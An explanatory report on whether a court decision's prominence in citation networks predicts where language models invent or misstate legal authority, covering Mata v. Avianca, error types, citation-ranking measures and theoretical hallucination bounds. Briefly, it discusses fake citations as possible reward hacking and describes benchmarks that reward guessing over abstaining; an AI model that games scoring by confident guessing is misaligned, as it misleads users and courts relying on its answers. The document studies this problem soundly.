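# Predicting where language models invent legal authority from the structure of citation networks

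## What counts as an invented legal authority

A legal authority is a source that a legal argument may rely on, such as a court decision, a statute or a regulation. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, sometimes cite authorities that do not exist or cite real ones for things they do not contain. Researchers usually call both errors hallucination. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) counted more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations.

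These errors may not be random. Courts cite a few decisions constantly and most hardly at all, and the famous ones appear often in the text a language model learns from. Citations between decisions form a network, and a researcher can look up a decision's place in it, as well as its court and year. If models make more errors about decisions at the edge of that network, a researcher could tell from the public record alone which citations deserve suspicion. Testing this requires some agreement on what counts as an error, starting with the citation itself.

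### The parts of a citation

American lawyers identify decisions in a standard form. They would cite the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023) like this:

*Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, 678 F. Supp. 3d 443 (S.D.N.Y. 2023)

The names identify the parties, Roberto Mata and the airline he sued, Avianca. "F. Supp. 3d" is the third series of the Federal Supplement, one of the reporters (sets of volumes that print court decisions). The decision begins on page 443 of volume 678, and the parentheses give the court and the year. The volume, reporter and page together make up the reporter citation. A writer who relies on a particular passage adds its page ("443, 461"), which lawyers call a pincite. Many decisions never appear in a reporter, and lawyers cite these by a number from a commercial database, such as 2019 WL 1396975, where WL stands for Westlaw.

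Much of the information in a case citation is redundant, which helps identify false citations. The case name and reporter citation should lead to the same decision, and the court and year should match that decision. In a false citation, at least one of these details usually doesn't fit the others.

Invented authority matters because American courts follow precedent. A court deciding a point of law looks to earlier decisions on the same point, some of which bind it, so a false account of a binding decision is a false account of the law. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model prone to such errors would quickly lose its professional use. In *Mata*, two New York lawyers opposed the airline's motion to dismiss with decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and stood by them after the court ordered copies. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, found bad faith and sanctioned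 both lawyers and their firm. His *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) lists harms beyond wasted time, including that the client may lose arguments that real precedents would have supported and that judges' names appear on opinions they never wrote.

### Courts, circuits and unpublished decisions

The federal courts have three levels. According to U.S. Courts' *Court Role and Structure*, 94 district courts try cases, 13 courts of appeals review their decisions, and the Supreme Court sits above them all. Twelve of the courts of appeals each cover a region, called a circuit. The thirteenth, the Federal Circuit, hears patent cases and cases on certain other subjects from the whole country. The reporter named in a citation usually shows the court's level. Supreme Court decisions appear in the *U.S. Reports* ("U.S."), court of appeals decisions in the *Federal Reporter* ("F.3d", for instance),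 and district court decisions in the *Federal Supplement*.

Which courts a decision binds depends on the level and region of the court that issued it. A Supreme Court ruling on federal law binds every court in the country. A published decision of a court of appeals binds the district courts in its circuit and, generally, later three-judge panels of the same court, but no courts in other circuits. Two circuits can therefore interpret the same statute in opposite ways for years. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) lists 97 such splits that opened or widened in 2025. A district court's decision binds no other court, though other judges may find it persuasive. Each state has its own courts, and its highest court has final authority on that state's law. A case can go from that court to the U.S. Supreme Court when it raises a federal question.

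Court levels differ greatly in output. The Supreme Court decided 68 argued cases in its 2024 term. In the year to September 2025, the twelve regional courts of appeals issued 24,318 opinions and orders on the merits and published 3,420 of them. The other 85.9% were "unpublished", a share that ranged from 61.9% in the First Circuit to 92.2% in the Ninth, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-12*.

The word "unpublished" is misleading, because the public can read many of these decisions and lawyers may cite them. They lack the force of precedent, and Brown, Ford and colleagues (2022) add in *Is Unpublished Unequal?* that the reasoning in these decisions is typically abbreviated. They are also hard to find. McAlister reports in *Missing Decisions* that in most circuits at least a quarter of decisions on the merits never reach Westlaw or its competitor Lexis. Free databases have gaps too. CourtListener,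 a free archive of court opinions, had no match for 2,854 of the 27,949 citations that Liu and colleagues extracted from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots could have written them.

A failed search does not prove that a case is invented. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who had used ChatGPT in *Mata*, testified that when he read that the airline's lawyers could not find his cases, he thought, "Maybe it's unpublished." That was a poor excuse for a citation to the *Federal Reporter*, because anyone with the volume can turn to the page. It would have been harder to dismiss for a Westlaw number or a bare docket number.

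### How a model writes a citation

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, which Dahl and colleagues write as Pr[*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁]. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. If the text so far is "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd., 925", training on many citations makes "F.3d" a likely continuation, followed by a page number, then a court and year in parentheses. This format is common to citations, but the digits depend on the particular case. If training has not fixed those digits, some are still more probable than others, and the software writes those. This process does not include checking a list of real cases. Developers can add that step by connecting the model to a database or the web, which is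 called retrieval. A model that answers without retrieval works "closed-book". Always picking the most probable token does not solve the problem, because that token can be wrong.

In *Mata*, ChatGPT invented the *Varghese* opinion, whose text cites other fakes. One is *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines Co.*, 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008). The real *Zicherman* is a 1996 Supreme Court decision at 516 U.S. 217. Another fake is *In re BDC 56 LLC*, 330 B.R. 466, supposedly from a bankruptcy court in New Hampshire. The real *BDC 56* is a Second Circuit decision at 330 F.3d 111. Both fake citations have the right name and volume number, but everything after that is wrong. The wrong parts are still consistent with each other, because F.3d publishes court of appeals decisions and the *Bankruptcy Reporter* publishes bankruptcy court decisions. This is roughly what one would expect if a single wrong token,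 the reporter's abbreviation, determined all the later ones, although two examples cannot establish it.

### Five errors from court filings

Liu and colleagues sorted the false citations in real filings into five types.

- The case does not exist. A plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" to a federal court in Nevada, and there is no such case.
- The name and the reporter citation do not match. A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* as 2019 WL 1396975, which is the number of *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a federal case from New York.
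- The page is wrong. A brief in *Gametek v. Zynga* sent the reader to page 67 of volume 409 of the *U.S. Reports* for a passage in *Benson* that is on page 68. This was a human slip, in a brief older than the chatbots.
- The quotation is altered or made up. In *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive* (2025) the plaintiff put a sentence about courts' power to police themselves in quotation marks and credited it to *Chambers v. NASCO*, which does not contain it.
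- The holding, meaning the rule a decision lays down, is misrepresented. A filing in *Jakes v. Youngblood* (2025) relied on *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule that people suing for defamation must identify the exact words and who spoke them. The opinion in *Blackwell* does not address the point.

One citation can have several of these faults, and some are easier to catch than others. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explain in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a database lookup exposes a non-existent case or a mismatched name. Finding the other errors requires the text of the opinion. Even the text may not be enough to catch a wrong page, because free databases often omit the official page numbers.

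### Fabrication and misstatement

Here, a fabrication is a cited authority that does not exist, or one whose name and reporter citation do not match. A misstatement is a false statement about an authority that does exist, such as a wrong page number, an altered quotation or a misrepresented holding. Misstatements are at least as serious as fabrications. Liu and colleagues consider misrepresented holdings the errors most likely to distort the outcome of a case.

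The definition depends only on the citation, not on how it came about. A brief in *Abbey v. United States*, also written before chatbots, cited *Vela v. City of Houston* as 216 F.3d 659 when the correct volume is 276. The definition makes this a fabrication, although the case is real and a reader could find it by name in a minute. Any count of fabrications will therefore include some slips of this kind.

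Published studies define hallucination differently, so their rates are not comparable without adjustment. Liu and colleagues count only non-existent cases and mismatched names, which is close to fabrication as defined here, and they describe the resulting rate as a conservative lower bound. Dahl and colleagues count any conflict between a model's answer and the legal facts. If a model gave the correct name and reporter citation for *Mata* but placed it in the Eastern District of New York, only Dahl and colleagues would count the answer as a hallucination.

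*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), whose questions cover science and medicine as well as law, classifies a real work cited with the wrong year or venue as real, and a real title paired with another work's authors as fabricated. It uses a separate label, "misgrounded", for real works cited for claims they do not support. The main analysis scores a whole response as fabricated if it contains even one fabricated or misgrounded citation.

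Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, are further away still. They asked models to name and summarise the law on everyday problems in three cities, and two lawyers compared each summary with the actual provision. A summary that was right in most essential respects but not all was a minor hallucination, and anything worse a major one. Some 54% of the 900 responses contained one or the other, but in only 0.5% did the law itself not exist. Nearly everything they measured is misstatement. (That includes references to a non-existent section of a real Act, since the Act exists.)

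The decisions missing from databases are mostly obscure, so a study that counted every failed lookup as a fabrication would find more fabrication in obscure law even if models were equally reliable everywhere. Naboulsi avoids this error at the lookup stage. When CourtListener cannot match a legal citation, Naboulsi records the citation as unverifiable and then checks it again with a web search.

### Errors about a given case and inventions on request

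Asking whether a case's place in the citation network can predict hallucination combines two questions. The first is whether a model will err about a given real case. Dahl and colleagues study this by drawing 5,000 cases from each level of the federal courts and asking models which court decided a case, who wrote the opinion or what it held. Every sampled case has a court, a year and a prominence, meaning how central it is in the network. Because the researchers choose the cases, they can make sure that obscure ones are well represented. They can then use ordinary statistical methods to predict from a case's features whether the model will answer correctly.

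The other question is whether a model will invent a case when someone asks it for support, as happened in *Mata*. Schwartz needed authority for the proposition that an airline's bankruptcy stops the clock on a claim under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. He told ChatGPT to "provide case law", then to "show me more cases", and it produced fake decisions, including *Varghese*. *Varghese* is not in the citation network. Before the scandal, its citation count would have been zero, the same as that of a real decision nobody had ever cited. The page number in its citation falls within *J.D. v. Azar*, and its docket number belongs to *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*, but the prominence of those cases doesn't explain why ChatGPT produced a case at all.

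In this situation, a researcher can measure how many real decisions deal with the Convention's time limit and how often later courts cite them, and can record which court the user asked for and whether any decision supports the proposition. The last of these may matter a great deal, because a model asked for a supporting case when none exists can only abstain or get it wrong. The airline's lawyers pointed out that Mata's side had cited no existing authority for the rule it needed. Naboulsi's question set deliberately separates legal questions that have a real but obscure answer (a district court decision with between 2 and 49 later citations) from those that have no correct answer.

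Mixing the two questions can spoil an analysis without anyone noticing. Suppose a model is asked for ten supporting cases and seven of those it gives are real. The three invented cases have no citation counts, so a comparison of well-cited and rarely cited answers leaves out the failures it was meant to explain. A mismatched citation is also hard to classify this way, because its name may belong to a famous case and its number to one that nobody cites.

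## How court decisions cite one another and how prominence is measured

Researchers compare the prominence of court decisions using the citations judges include in their opinions. In a citation network, each decision is a point, or node, and an arrow runs from the citing decision to the one it cites. Almost all the arrows point back in time because courts can rarely cite decisions that have not yet been issued.

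*Network Analysis and the Law* (Fowler, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) illustrates this with five Supreme Court decisions on abortion. *Roe v. Wade* (1973) is the oldest, and the other four all cite it. *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992) is the newest, and it cites the other four but none of them cites it. The researchers then built the same kind of graph for the 26,681 majority opinions that the Court issued between 1791 and 2005. They started from the Court's own list of cases, corrected it against a commercial database, and removed short unsigned decisions issued without argument. They looked up each remaining case in Shepard's Citations, a commercial index of the later decisions that cite a given one, and kept only citations in other majority opinions, which excluded those in dissents.

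Choices like these change the numbers, because citations are always counted within a particular collection. Fowler and Jeon (2008), in *The authority of Supreme Court precedent*, had a program search the text of the *U.S. Reports* for citations and kept the short unsigned decisions. Their network ends in 2002 and has 30,288 opinions and 220,500 citations. *Roe* has 82 incoming citations in one network and 91 in the other. *Casey* has 25 and 12, and the three extra years of data may explain only part of that gap.

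The collection can also cover far more than one court. Adusumilli, Brown and colleagues, in *The Structure and Dynamics of Modern United States Federal Case Law*, took 1,317,233 opinions from all levels of the federal courts from CourtListener and found 11,451,351 citations between them, or 8.69 per opinion. They excluded citations to state decisions, statutes and anything else outside the database. In the resulting network, 299,973 opinions (23%) neither cite another opinion nor are cited by one. Many of these presumably cite only sources that the network excludes.

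### Most decisions get few citations

The largest early count of American citations is in Smith (2005), *The Web of Law*. At Smith's request, LexisNexis, which owns Shepard's, counted the citations to nearly four million federal and state decisions. *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby* had the most, about 17,000. This 1986 Supreme Court decision concerns summary judgment, the procedure by which a judge decides a case without a trial, and federal judges constantly rule on requests for it. Roughly 400,000 decisions had only one citation each. Smith took this to be the decision's citation of itself, which would mean that no other court had ever cited about a tenth of American case law, though a note in the draft marks that reading as uncertain.

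beSpacific's *Study Reveals Extremely Limited Scope of Legal Citations* quotes an abstract under Smith's name with more dramatic figures: the top 1,000 cases receive about 80% of all citations, and the top 2% of Supreme Court cases receive 96% of the citations to that court. The 80% is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. If each of the top 1,000 cases had as many citations as *Liberty Lobby*, they would have 17 million in total. That would be 80% of all citations only if the average American decision had about five, and the real top 1,000 must have far fewer than 17 million because counts fall steeply below the leader. The 96% cannot be true of the Supreme Court's citations to itself. In Fowler and colleagues' network, no case has more than 355 citations and the average is 9.1, so the top 2% could have at most 78%. Citations from lower courts may be more concentrated. The abstract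 of Smith's published version of *The Web of Law* keeps the claim that a small number of cases dominate but gives neither percentage.

Fowler and colleagues' own figures are a safer guide. Half of the Supreme Court's majority opinions have five or fewer citations from later majority opinions, and a quarter have two or fewer. Their data also count how often three groups of courts (the Supreme Court itself, the federal courts of appeals and the state courts) cite each Supreme Court precedent in a given year. The median is zero for every group, while the maximum for the courts of appeals is 3,518. The long tail of rarely cited decisions therefore includes many from the most-watched court in the country, as well as those of the district courts.

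Smith argues that almost any subset of American case law, such as the decisions on a single topic, should have the same lopsided distribution of citations. If so, even when someone asks a model about a narrow subject, a handful of the relevant cases would have most of the citations and the rest would be obscure. However, Smith did not test this topic by topic, and some preliminary hand counts suggested that decisions of the least prestigious courts depart from the pattern.

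### The power-law dispute

Smith claimed something more specific than skew, namely that citations follow a power law. Under a power law, the share of decisions with *k* citations is

*p*(*k*) ∝ *k*^(−α)

for some constant α. Taking logarithms turns this into log *p*(*k*) = constant − α log *k*, which is a straight line. Smith plotted the counts on logarithmic axes, fitted a line and obtained an R-squared of 0.832 for all cases and 0.833 for the Supreme Court alone. On this basis Smith concluded that case law is in all likelihood a "scale-free" network like the World Wide Web. Such a network can arise through preferential attachment, in which well-cited cases attract new citations because they are already well cited.

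An R-squared of 0.83 means that the line accounts for 83% of the variation in the logged counts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many steeply falling curves look fairly straight on logarithmic axes, and R-squared for one line does not show whether another curve would fit better. Smith's graph for all cases bulges away from the line, and Smith concedes in a footnote that the fit is "hardly perfect". Smith guessed that this was because precedents attract fewer citations as they age.

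Computational Legal Studies, a website on quantitative legal research, raised the statistical problem when discussing a later paper with findings like Smith's. It recommended a test by Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman that can distinguish a true power law from a distribution that is merely very skewed. The test finds the exponent that makes the observed counts most probable, then generates artificial data from that power law and checks whether they differ from the curve as much as the real data do. Researchers can test rival distributions in a similar way. Smith's published abstract is more cautious than the draft, calling the network "scale-free, or similar" and describing the citation counts with two power laws joined together.

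Citations are skewed whether or not they follow a power law, because the skew is measured from simple counts rather than a fitted curve. The skew is most of what a researcher needs to predict a model's errors. A true power law would let the researcher calculate how many decisions lie at each level of obscurity from one exponent, instead of having to count them.

### In-degree, authority scores and PageRank

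The simplest measure of prominence is in-degree, the number of later decisions that cite a given decision. Let *a*ⱼᵢ be 1 if decision *j* cites decision *i*, and 0 if it does not. Then

in-degree(*i*) = Σⱼ *a*ⱼᵢ

In-degree counts every citation equally, whether it comes from a landmark or an obscure decision. In a network of five decisions where B and C cite A, and D and E cite B, both A and B have an in-degree of 2. This count does not reflect that B, which cites A, is itself cited twice, while D and E are not cited at all.

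Eigenvector centrality uses that information by making each decision's score proportional to the sum of the scores of the decisions that cite it. It fails in the small network because every score is zero. No decision cites C, D or E, so they score zero. B is cited only by two of these decisions, and A only by B and C, so A and B score zero too. Fowler and colleagues point to a milder form of the same problem in the real network, where uncited decisions add nothing to the scores of the decisions they cite, which lowers the scores of recent decisions.

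They prefer a method that the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg devised for web pages, which gives each decision two scores. A high authority score means that good hubs cite the decision, and a high hub score means that the decision cites good authorities. ("Authority" here is a technical term for a score and does not mean a legal source.) With *x* for authority and *y* for hub,

*x*ᵢ ∝ Σⱼ *a*ⱼᵢ *y*ⱼ  and  *y*ᵢ ∝ Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ

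A computer starts with equal scores, applies the two rules in turn, rescales so that the squares of each set of scores add up to 1, and repeats until the scores barely change. For the five abortion decisions, *Roe* ends with an authority score of 0.66 and a hub score of 0, while *Casey* ends with an authority score of 0 and a hub score of 0.66. *Thornburgh v. American College* (1986), which cites two of the others and is cited by two, gets 0.43 for both.

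In the network of A to E, this method ranks A and B equally. B and C get hub scores for citing A, and D and E get the same hub scores for citing B. The citations B receives don't raise its hub score, which depends only on the decisions it cites.

PageRank, the score Google used to rank web pages, does separate them. Imagine a reader who opens a decision at random. With probability *d*, called the damping factor and usually set at 0.85, the reader follows one of its citations, chosen at random. Otherwise the reader jumps to any decision in the network. A decision's PageRank is the share of time the reader spends there in the long run:

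PR(*i*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* Σⱼ *a*ⱼᵢ PR(*j*)/out(*j*)

where *N* is the number of decisions and out(*j*) is the number that *j* cites. A decision that cites nothing, such as A, counts as citing every decision in the network once.

C, D and E are uncited, so each has the same score, *c*. B has *c* plus 0.85 of what D and E pass on, which is *c* + 0.85 × 2*c* = 2.7*c*. A has *c* plus 0.85 of what B and C pass on, which is *c* + 0.85 × 3.7*c* = 4.145*c*. The five scores must add up to 1, so *c* is about 0.10.

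| Decision | In-degree | Authority score | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| B | 2 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| C, D and E (each) | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

In law, PageRank favours old cases because following a citation almost always leads to an older decision. Smith adds that a citation stays in the record forever, whereas website owners have to maintain their links. A case with 500 citations but none in the last forty years probably carries less weight than one with 50 in the last two years. Smith therefore suggests discounting old citations, and also giving more weight to those from higher courts. Dahl and colleagues use ordinary PageRank to measure the prominence of the federal cases they ask models about.

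### Checking the scores against courts and experts

Fowler and colleagues tested whether a case's scores in one year predicted how often courts would cite it in the next. They used 2.4 million combinations of case and year and controlled for the case's age and its citations the year before. When they entered authority score and in-degree together, a rise of one standard deviation in authority score raised the probability of a Supreme Court citation by 51%, compared with 32% for in-degree. For state courts the figures were 64% and 33%. In the federal courts of appeals, in-degree was the stronger predictor, at 40% compared with 25% for authority score.

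They also tested expert opinion as a rival predictor. Appearing on *Congressional Quarterly*'s list of important cases helped predict later citation by the Supreme Court, but much less than the authority score did. A rise of one standard deviation was associated with a 12% increase in later citation for the list and a 71% increase for the score.

All of this predicts citations from citations, so it is partly circular. Fowler and Jeon instead asked whether authority scores could reproduce the experts' lists. The ten highest-scoring cases all appear on at least one of three such lists. One of them is *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), a free speech case that *Congressional Quarterly* left out of its 1979 guide but had added by the 1997 edition. *Speiser* already ranked among the top ten in a network limited to decisions from before 1979.

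How much authority scores improve on a plain citation count depends on the list. For the *Oxford Guide*'s list, in-degree used on its own reduces deviance, a measure of misfit, by 27%, and the authority score on its own reduces it by 29%, only slightly more. For the Legal Information Institute's list, the reductions are 22% and 30%.

Hitt's *Measuring Precedent in a Judicial Hierarchy* reanalysed Fowler and Jeon's data and found the measures so highly correlated that they could be treated as one. In Fowler and colleagues' data, in-degree accounts for only 23% of the variation in authority scores, which seems to conflict with Hitt's finding. But they compared a percentile rank, which cannot exceed 1, with a raw count that runs to 355, and a straight line fits such a pair poorly even if both put the cases in a similar order. The choice of measure therefore probably matters less within the Supreme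 Court's own network than the 23% figure suggests.

### Precedents rise and fade

A decision's authority score can fall even though its in-degree cannot. Fowler and colleagues follow two decisions about suspected communists, *Dennis v. United States* (1951) and *Barenblatt v. United States* (1959). Both gained citations until the 1970s and then stopped. Their authority scores dropped from about 1973, largely because the cases that cited them were also losing authority.

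Fowler and Jeon recalculated every case's score for each year of the Court's history. Scores peaked on average 25.5 years after the decision for cases on the experts' lists and 27.2 years after it for the rest. The listed cases peaked much higher, at 0.029 compared with 0.004 for the rest. Thirty years after the peak, they had lost 53% of their peak score, compared with 69% for the rest.

Decisions that the Court later overruled had been more prominent than most, with an average score of 0.016 when they were overruled, compared with 0.004 for other cases. The average overruling decision took about ten years to become more prominent than the one it replaced. A case can therefore still be prominent after it stops being good law, and a lawyer who relies on it makes a serious mistake even though the case is real.

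The Court's interests also shift. In 1955, 19 of the 20 cases with the highest authority scores mainly concerned Congress's power over interstate commerce. By 2005, most of the top 20 concerned the First Amendment, with *Cantwell v. Connecticut* (1940), on religious freedom, in first place. *Liberty Lobby* is not in the 2005 top 20, although it has more citations than any other American case in Smith's count. Authority scores are higher for cases in groups that cite one another heavily, and Fowler and colleagues' network includes only citations made by the Supreme Court itself.

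### Being noticed and being followed

Hitt objects that such scores measure whether judges notice a precedent, not whether they apply it, since a judge may cite a case in passing or to criticise it. Shepard's marks a decision as "followed" only when a later opinion expressly relies on it. Hitt collected these marks for Supreme Court precedents from 1946 to 2010, at all three levels of the federal courts. District courts produce far more opinions than the Supreme Court, so Hitt standardised the counts within each level before adding them up.

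The resulting top ten has no case in common with the top ten by Supreme Court citations. *Gideon v. Wainwright* and *Mapp v. Ohio*, which every law student knows, give way to cases like *Slack v. McDaniel* and *Farmer v. Brennan*, which set out tests that lower courts apply routinely. *Farmer* lays down when prison officials are liable for failing to protect an inmate. District courts had followed it close to 10,000 times, while only three Supreme Court opinions had cited it. The average precedent of the period had about 10.7 Supreme Court citations. (Hitt's article gives *Farmer*'s reporter citation as 511 U.S. 525. The case begins on page 825, so by the definition used here this is a fabrication, and a human one.)

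As a further test, Hitt identified 146 decisions in which a majority of the justices had rejected each reason offered for the result. In *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer* (1949), a company from the District of Columbia wanted to sue a Virginia business in federal court. Two justices thought the Constitution already allowed this, and three others thought Congress could allow it. The five together gave the company a majority, although most of the Court rejected each argument. Lower courts can hardly follow such a ruling, because they cannot tell which reasoning to apply, so a good measure of legal influence should rank these cases low. Counts of "followed" ranked them low at every level, but Supreme Court citations ranked them higher than other cases, presumably because the justices kept returning to clarify them.

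Hitt's objection is strong if the aim is to measure influence on the law, but weaker for predicting what a language model gets wrong, since even a passing or hostile citation puts the case's name and number into print. Hitt's figures for *Farmer* matter more for this purpose, because a network of Supreme Court opinions would class the case as obscure even though its name appears in thousands of district court rulings. A case's measured prominence can depend far more on which courts' citations a study counts than on whether the study uses in-degree or an authority score.

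### Court level, age and jurisdiction

A decision's citation count is closely tied to its court, year and jurisdiction.

Court level is the factor most plainly connected to prominence. Adusumilli and colleagues ranked every federal opinion by combining degree, eigenvector centrality and betweenness (how often a decision lies on the shortest path between two others). The ten highest-ranked opinions all come from the Supreme Court, and its decisions dominate the top 1,000, as one would expect from the rules on which courts a decision binds. Individual cases can rank differently on each measure. *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, on how far courts should defer to government agencies, ranks 4th by betweenness, 13th by degree and 42nd by eigenvector centrality, all far from the long tail.

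A decision's age affects its citation count mainly at the extremes. Recent decisions have had little time to collect citations, and very old ones date from before judges routinely cited precedent. According to Fowler and Jeon, hardly any eighteenth-century decisions in the *U.S. Reports* cite an earlier one, while by 1900 about 90% do. For decisions between these extremes, Fowler and colleagues find that the average number of incoming citations stays fairly constant from one year of decision to the next.

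Fowler and Jeon also report a dip for decisions from 1953 to 1969, when Earl Warren was Chief Justice, and attribute it to that Court's readiness to break with precedent. Part of the dip may come from their keeping short unsigned decisions in the network. The *U.S. Reports* printed many of these alongside the full opinions between 1957 and 1970. Fowler and colleagues, by contrast, removed 2,480 such decisions, 77% of them from those years, because including them would have biased the results.

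A decision's citation count depends partly on its jurisdiction because judges prefer to cite their own court or one above it, as Smith notes. A ruling from a small state has fewer later decisions that might cite it than one from a large state, however good its reasoning. A network may also leave out state decisions altogether, as Adusumilli and colleagues' does. Citation counts are even harder to compare between countries, since courts differ in how many decisions they issue and how freely they cite.

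*Common Law Evolution and Judicial Impact in the Age of Information* (Whalen, Uzzi and Mukherjee, 2017) examines opinions from the supreme courts of the United States, Canada and India. For each opinion, it measures the average age of the precedents cited and how widely those ages vary. About a fifth of opinions cite mostly recent cases along with a few much older ones. In all three countries, these opinions were more than twice as likely as others to become highly influential, as measured by later citations. A decision's prominence is therefore partly predictable from the precedents it cites on the day it appears, although the study does not show that citing this way causes the later influence.

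These overlaps make it hard to tell which predictor explains a model's errors. If a model errs more often about district court decisions than about Supreme Court decisions, the reason could be the level of the court, but district court decisions also have fewer citations and are more often unpublished. Naboulsi's obscure legal answers are all rarely cited district court decisions, so low court level and low citation count go together by design. Regression on several predictors at once can help to separate them, but only if the sample contains enough cases that rank high on one predictor and low on another. Many Supreme Court opinions fit this description, since the Court itself has rarely cited them. A researcher would still have to check how often lower courts cite these opinions before calling any of them obscure, or cases like *Farmer* would be misclassified.

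## Why rarely repeated facts should be invented more often

If a case's in-degree predicts language models' errors about it, the likeliest reason is that heavily cited cases are repeated more often in the training text. When thousands of opinions cite a case, its name and number appear in that text thousands of times, while those of an uncited case may appear once or not at all. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, under certain assumptions, the share of facts appearing exactly once in the training text sets a minimum rate of false output.

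### Facts that follow no rule

The proof applies only to arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from a rule. Kalai and Vempala's example is that someone called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. If the training text doesn't mention that lunch, a model can't infer from the rest of the text whether it happened. The inequality 17 < 252,395 is not arbitrary, because a model that has learned to compare numbers can get it right without having seen it in training.

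A reporter citation is mostly arbitrary. Volume numbers rise over time and the reporter depends on the court, so a model can get those parts right for a case it has no record of, but the page number follows no rule. Nothing about Roberto Mata's dispute with Avianca determines that the opinion in volume 678 begins on page 443.

### Estimating what the training text left out

Suppose the training text consists of *n* true statements, drawn independently from some larger source. The source will also contain true statements that the draw missed. The chance that the next statement drawn would be one of these is called the missing mass. Nobody can observe it directly, but the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The Good-Turing estimate is

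MF = (number of facts that appear exactly once) / *n*

Kalai and Vempala call facts that appear only once "monofacts" (MF). If a text contains 100,000 mentions of facts, and 20,000 of those are of monofacts, an estimated 20% of further mentions would be of facts that haven't yet appeared.

This works because the mentions are independent draws, so a new mention should behave much like one removed at random from the 100,000. The removed mention's fact will be missing from the other 99,999 exactly when the text mentioned it only once, which happens 20% of the time. A new mention should therefore have about a 20% chance of stating a fact that isn't in the text.

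The estimate is a share of mentions, not of distinct facts. If the remaining 80,000 mentions covered 10,000 facts, two-thirds of the distinct facts would appear just once, but the estimate would still be 20%.

### The lower bound

A model is calibrated, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, if the statements it generates with a given probability have that same probability, on average, in the source. In the example, a fifth of new text from the source consists of statements missing from the training text, so about a fifth of a calibrated model's output must also consist of such statements. The model cannot distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so about a fifth of its output will be false. A model that only repeated its training text would avoid this, but it would be badly calibrated, because it would give no probability to a fifth of what the source produces.

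The formal result assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each document states at most one such fact and that the model writes without a prompt. It also needs two assumptions about the statements. False ones must greatly outnumber true ones: there are at most *e*^(−*s*) true statements for each false one, for some number *s*. And given the training text, every unseen statement must be equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability in the source, which Kalai and Vempala call regularity. Then, for any training method, with probability at least 1 − δ,

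hallucination rate ≥ MF − Mis − 3*e*^(−*s*)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/*n*)

The hallucination rate here is the probability that a generated statement is false. Mis measures miscalibration on a scale from 0 to 1. The third term accounts for unseen statements that happen to be true, and the last term accounts for sampling error in the Good-Turing estimate.

If the example has a million false statements for each true one, Mis is 0.03, and δ is 0.01, the bound is 0.20 − 0.03 − 0.0003 − 0.0196, or about 0.15. This means that, with 99% probability, at least 15% of what the model generates is false.

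No general lower bound on the hallucination rate could be much higher. Kalai and Vempala describe an algorithm that outputs a random unseen statement with probability MF and otherwise repeats something from the training text. It would be useless as a language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and its hallucination rate never exceeds MF.

### Adding questions and "I don't know"

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to models that are asked questions, as they usually are, and can decline to answer. It starts from the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid. Half the test statements are true and drawn from the source, and half are false and picked at random. Any language model can do this sorting if we accept each statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements.

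Both kinds of sorting mistake imply false output. Each false statement that passes has a probability above 1/|E| of being the model's output. When true statements fail, the model has given them too little probability, and in a calibrated model the shortfall must go to other low-probability statements, nearly all of them false. Adding the two gives

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − miscalibration

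where |V| is the number of valid statements. So a model that generates few errors must also be good at recognising them. For someone's birthday, when the training text doesn't give it, no method can separate the right date from 364 wrong ones.

Applied to questions that each have one arbitrary right answer, this leads back to facts that appear once. Let SR be the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples *N*, and now let |E| be the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With at least 99% probability,

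error rate ≥ SR − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − miscalibration

This version of the bound needs far more data than the first. With 100,000 examples the third term is 33 percentage points, which exceeds a rate of 20%, but with a billion examples it is half a point. The second term depends on the question, and is negligible for a page number, which could take hundreds of wrong values. For the question of which of nine justices wrote an opinion, it is 2/8, or 25 points, so the bound implies very little.

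These results apply to base models, which have only learned to predict text. This training tends to produce calibration, because if scaling a group of probabilities up or down would improve the predictions, training will usually make that change. Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would not be calibrated in this sense.

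### Why later training may leave the guessing in place

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it helpful and accurate, and this could teach it to abstain when it is likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage abstaining. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives partial credit.

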